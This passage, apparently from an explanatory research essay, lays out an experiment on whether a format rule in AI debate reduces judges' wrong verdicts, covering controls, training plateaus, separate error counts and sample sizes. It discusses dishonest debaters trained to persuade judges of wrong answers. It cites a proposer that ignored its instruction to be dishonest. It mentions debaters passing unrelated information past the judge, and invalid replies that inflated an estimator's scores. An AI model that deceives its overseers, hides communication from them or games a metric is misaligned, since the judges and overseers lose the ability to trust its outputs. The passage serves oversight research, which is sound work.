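2. Assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Train both without the rule until they stop improving, then count the wrong verdicts on new questions.
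3. Apply the rule to the same debaters without further training, and count again.
4. Make two copies of the debaters. Train one copy under the rule and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
5. Count the wrong verdicts for both copies.

The copy that trains without the rule serves as a control, like the small-business cards in the CARD Act study. Suppose its wrong verdicts rise from 30 to 33 during the additional training. Then 3 of the 12 new errors under the rule may be due to more practice at persuasion. Subtracting them lowers D to 9/20, or 0.45.

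The design assigns answers because a debater told to be dishonest may stop following that instruction. Kenton and colleagues told a proposer to give wrong answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, which is encouraging but would leave the experiment with no dishonest debater to study. Both sides also need to train. In preliminary runs, debates against a critic that did not learn worked no better than training with no critic.

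A steady win rate doesn't show that the debaters have finished adapting, since both sides may be improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching each version of a debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40 percent of the training run, the later versions no longer did consistently better. The final count should come after a plateau like this.

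The experiment should count accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately, because a strict format could reduce the first and increase the second, and a single error total would not show this. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, but rejected right answers about equally often in both.

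Researchers should also count debates that break the format. Guan and Hou found that some of their estimator's apparently perfect scores came from replies that contained no valid probability. A format rule could look effective in the same way if researchers dropped every debate that broke it.

A hundred independent debates in each count would be too few. The 95 percent confidence interval for a D of 0.6 would run from about 0.1 to 1.1, so the rule might have removed most of the errors or none. With 2,000 debates in each count, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.7. Training also varies from run to run, so the whole procedure would need to be repeated several times.

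No published debate experiment provides all of these counts. Kenton and colleagues came closest by comparing critics with and without a word limit, but they gave no detailed figures for the runs without one. They also note that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to recognize on questions without a clear right answer. A low D in mathematics would therefore be weak evidence that a rule also works in debates about policy or ethics.

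The experiment would also not detect displacement that leaves the verdict correct, such as when unrelated information is passed, as Holland and colleagues describe. Detecting that would require asking the judge about matters outside the question, both before and after the debate.
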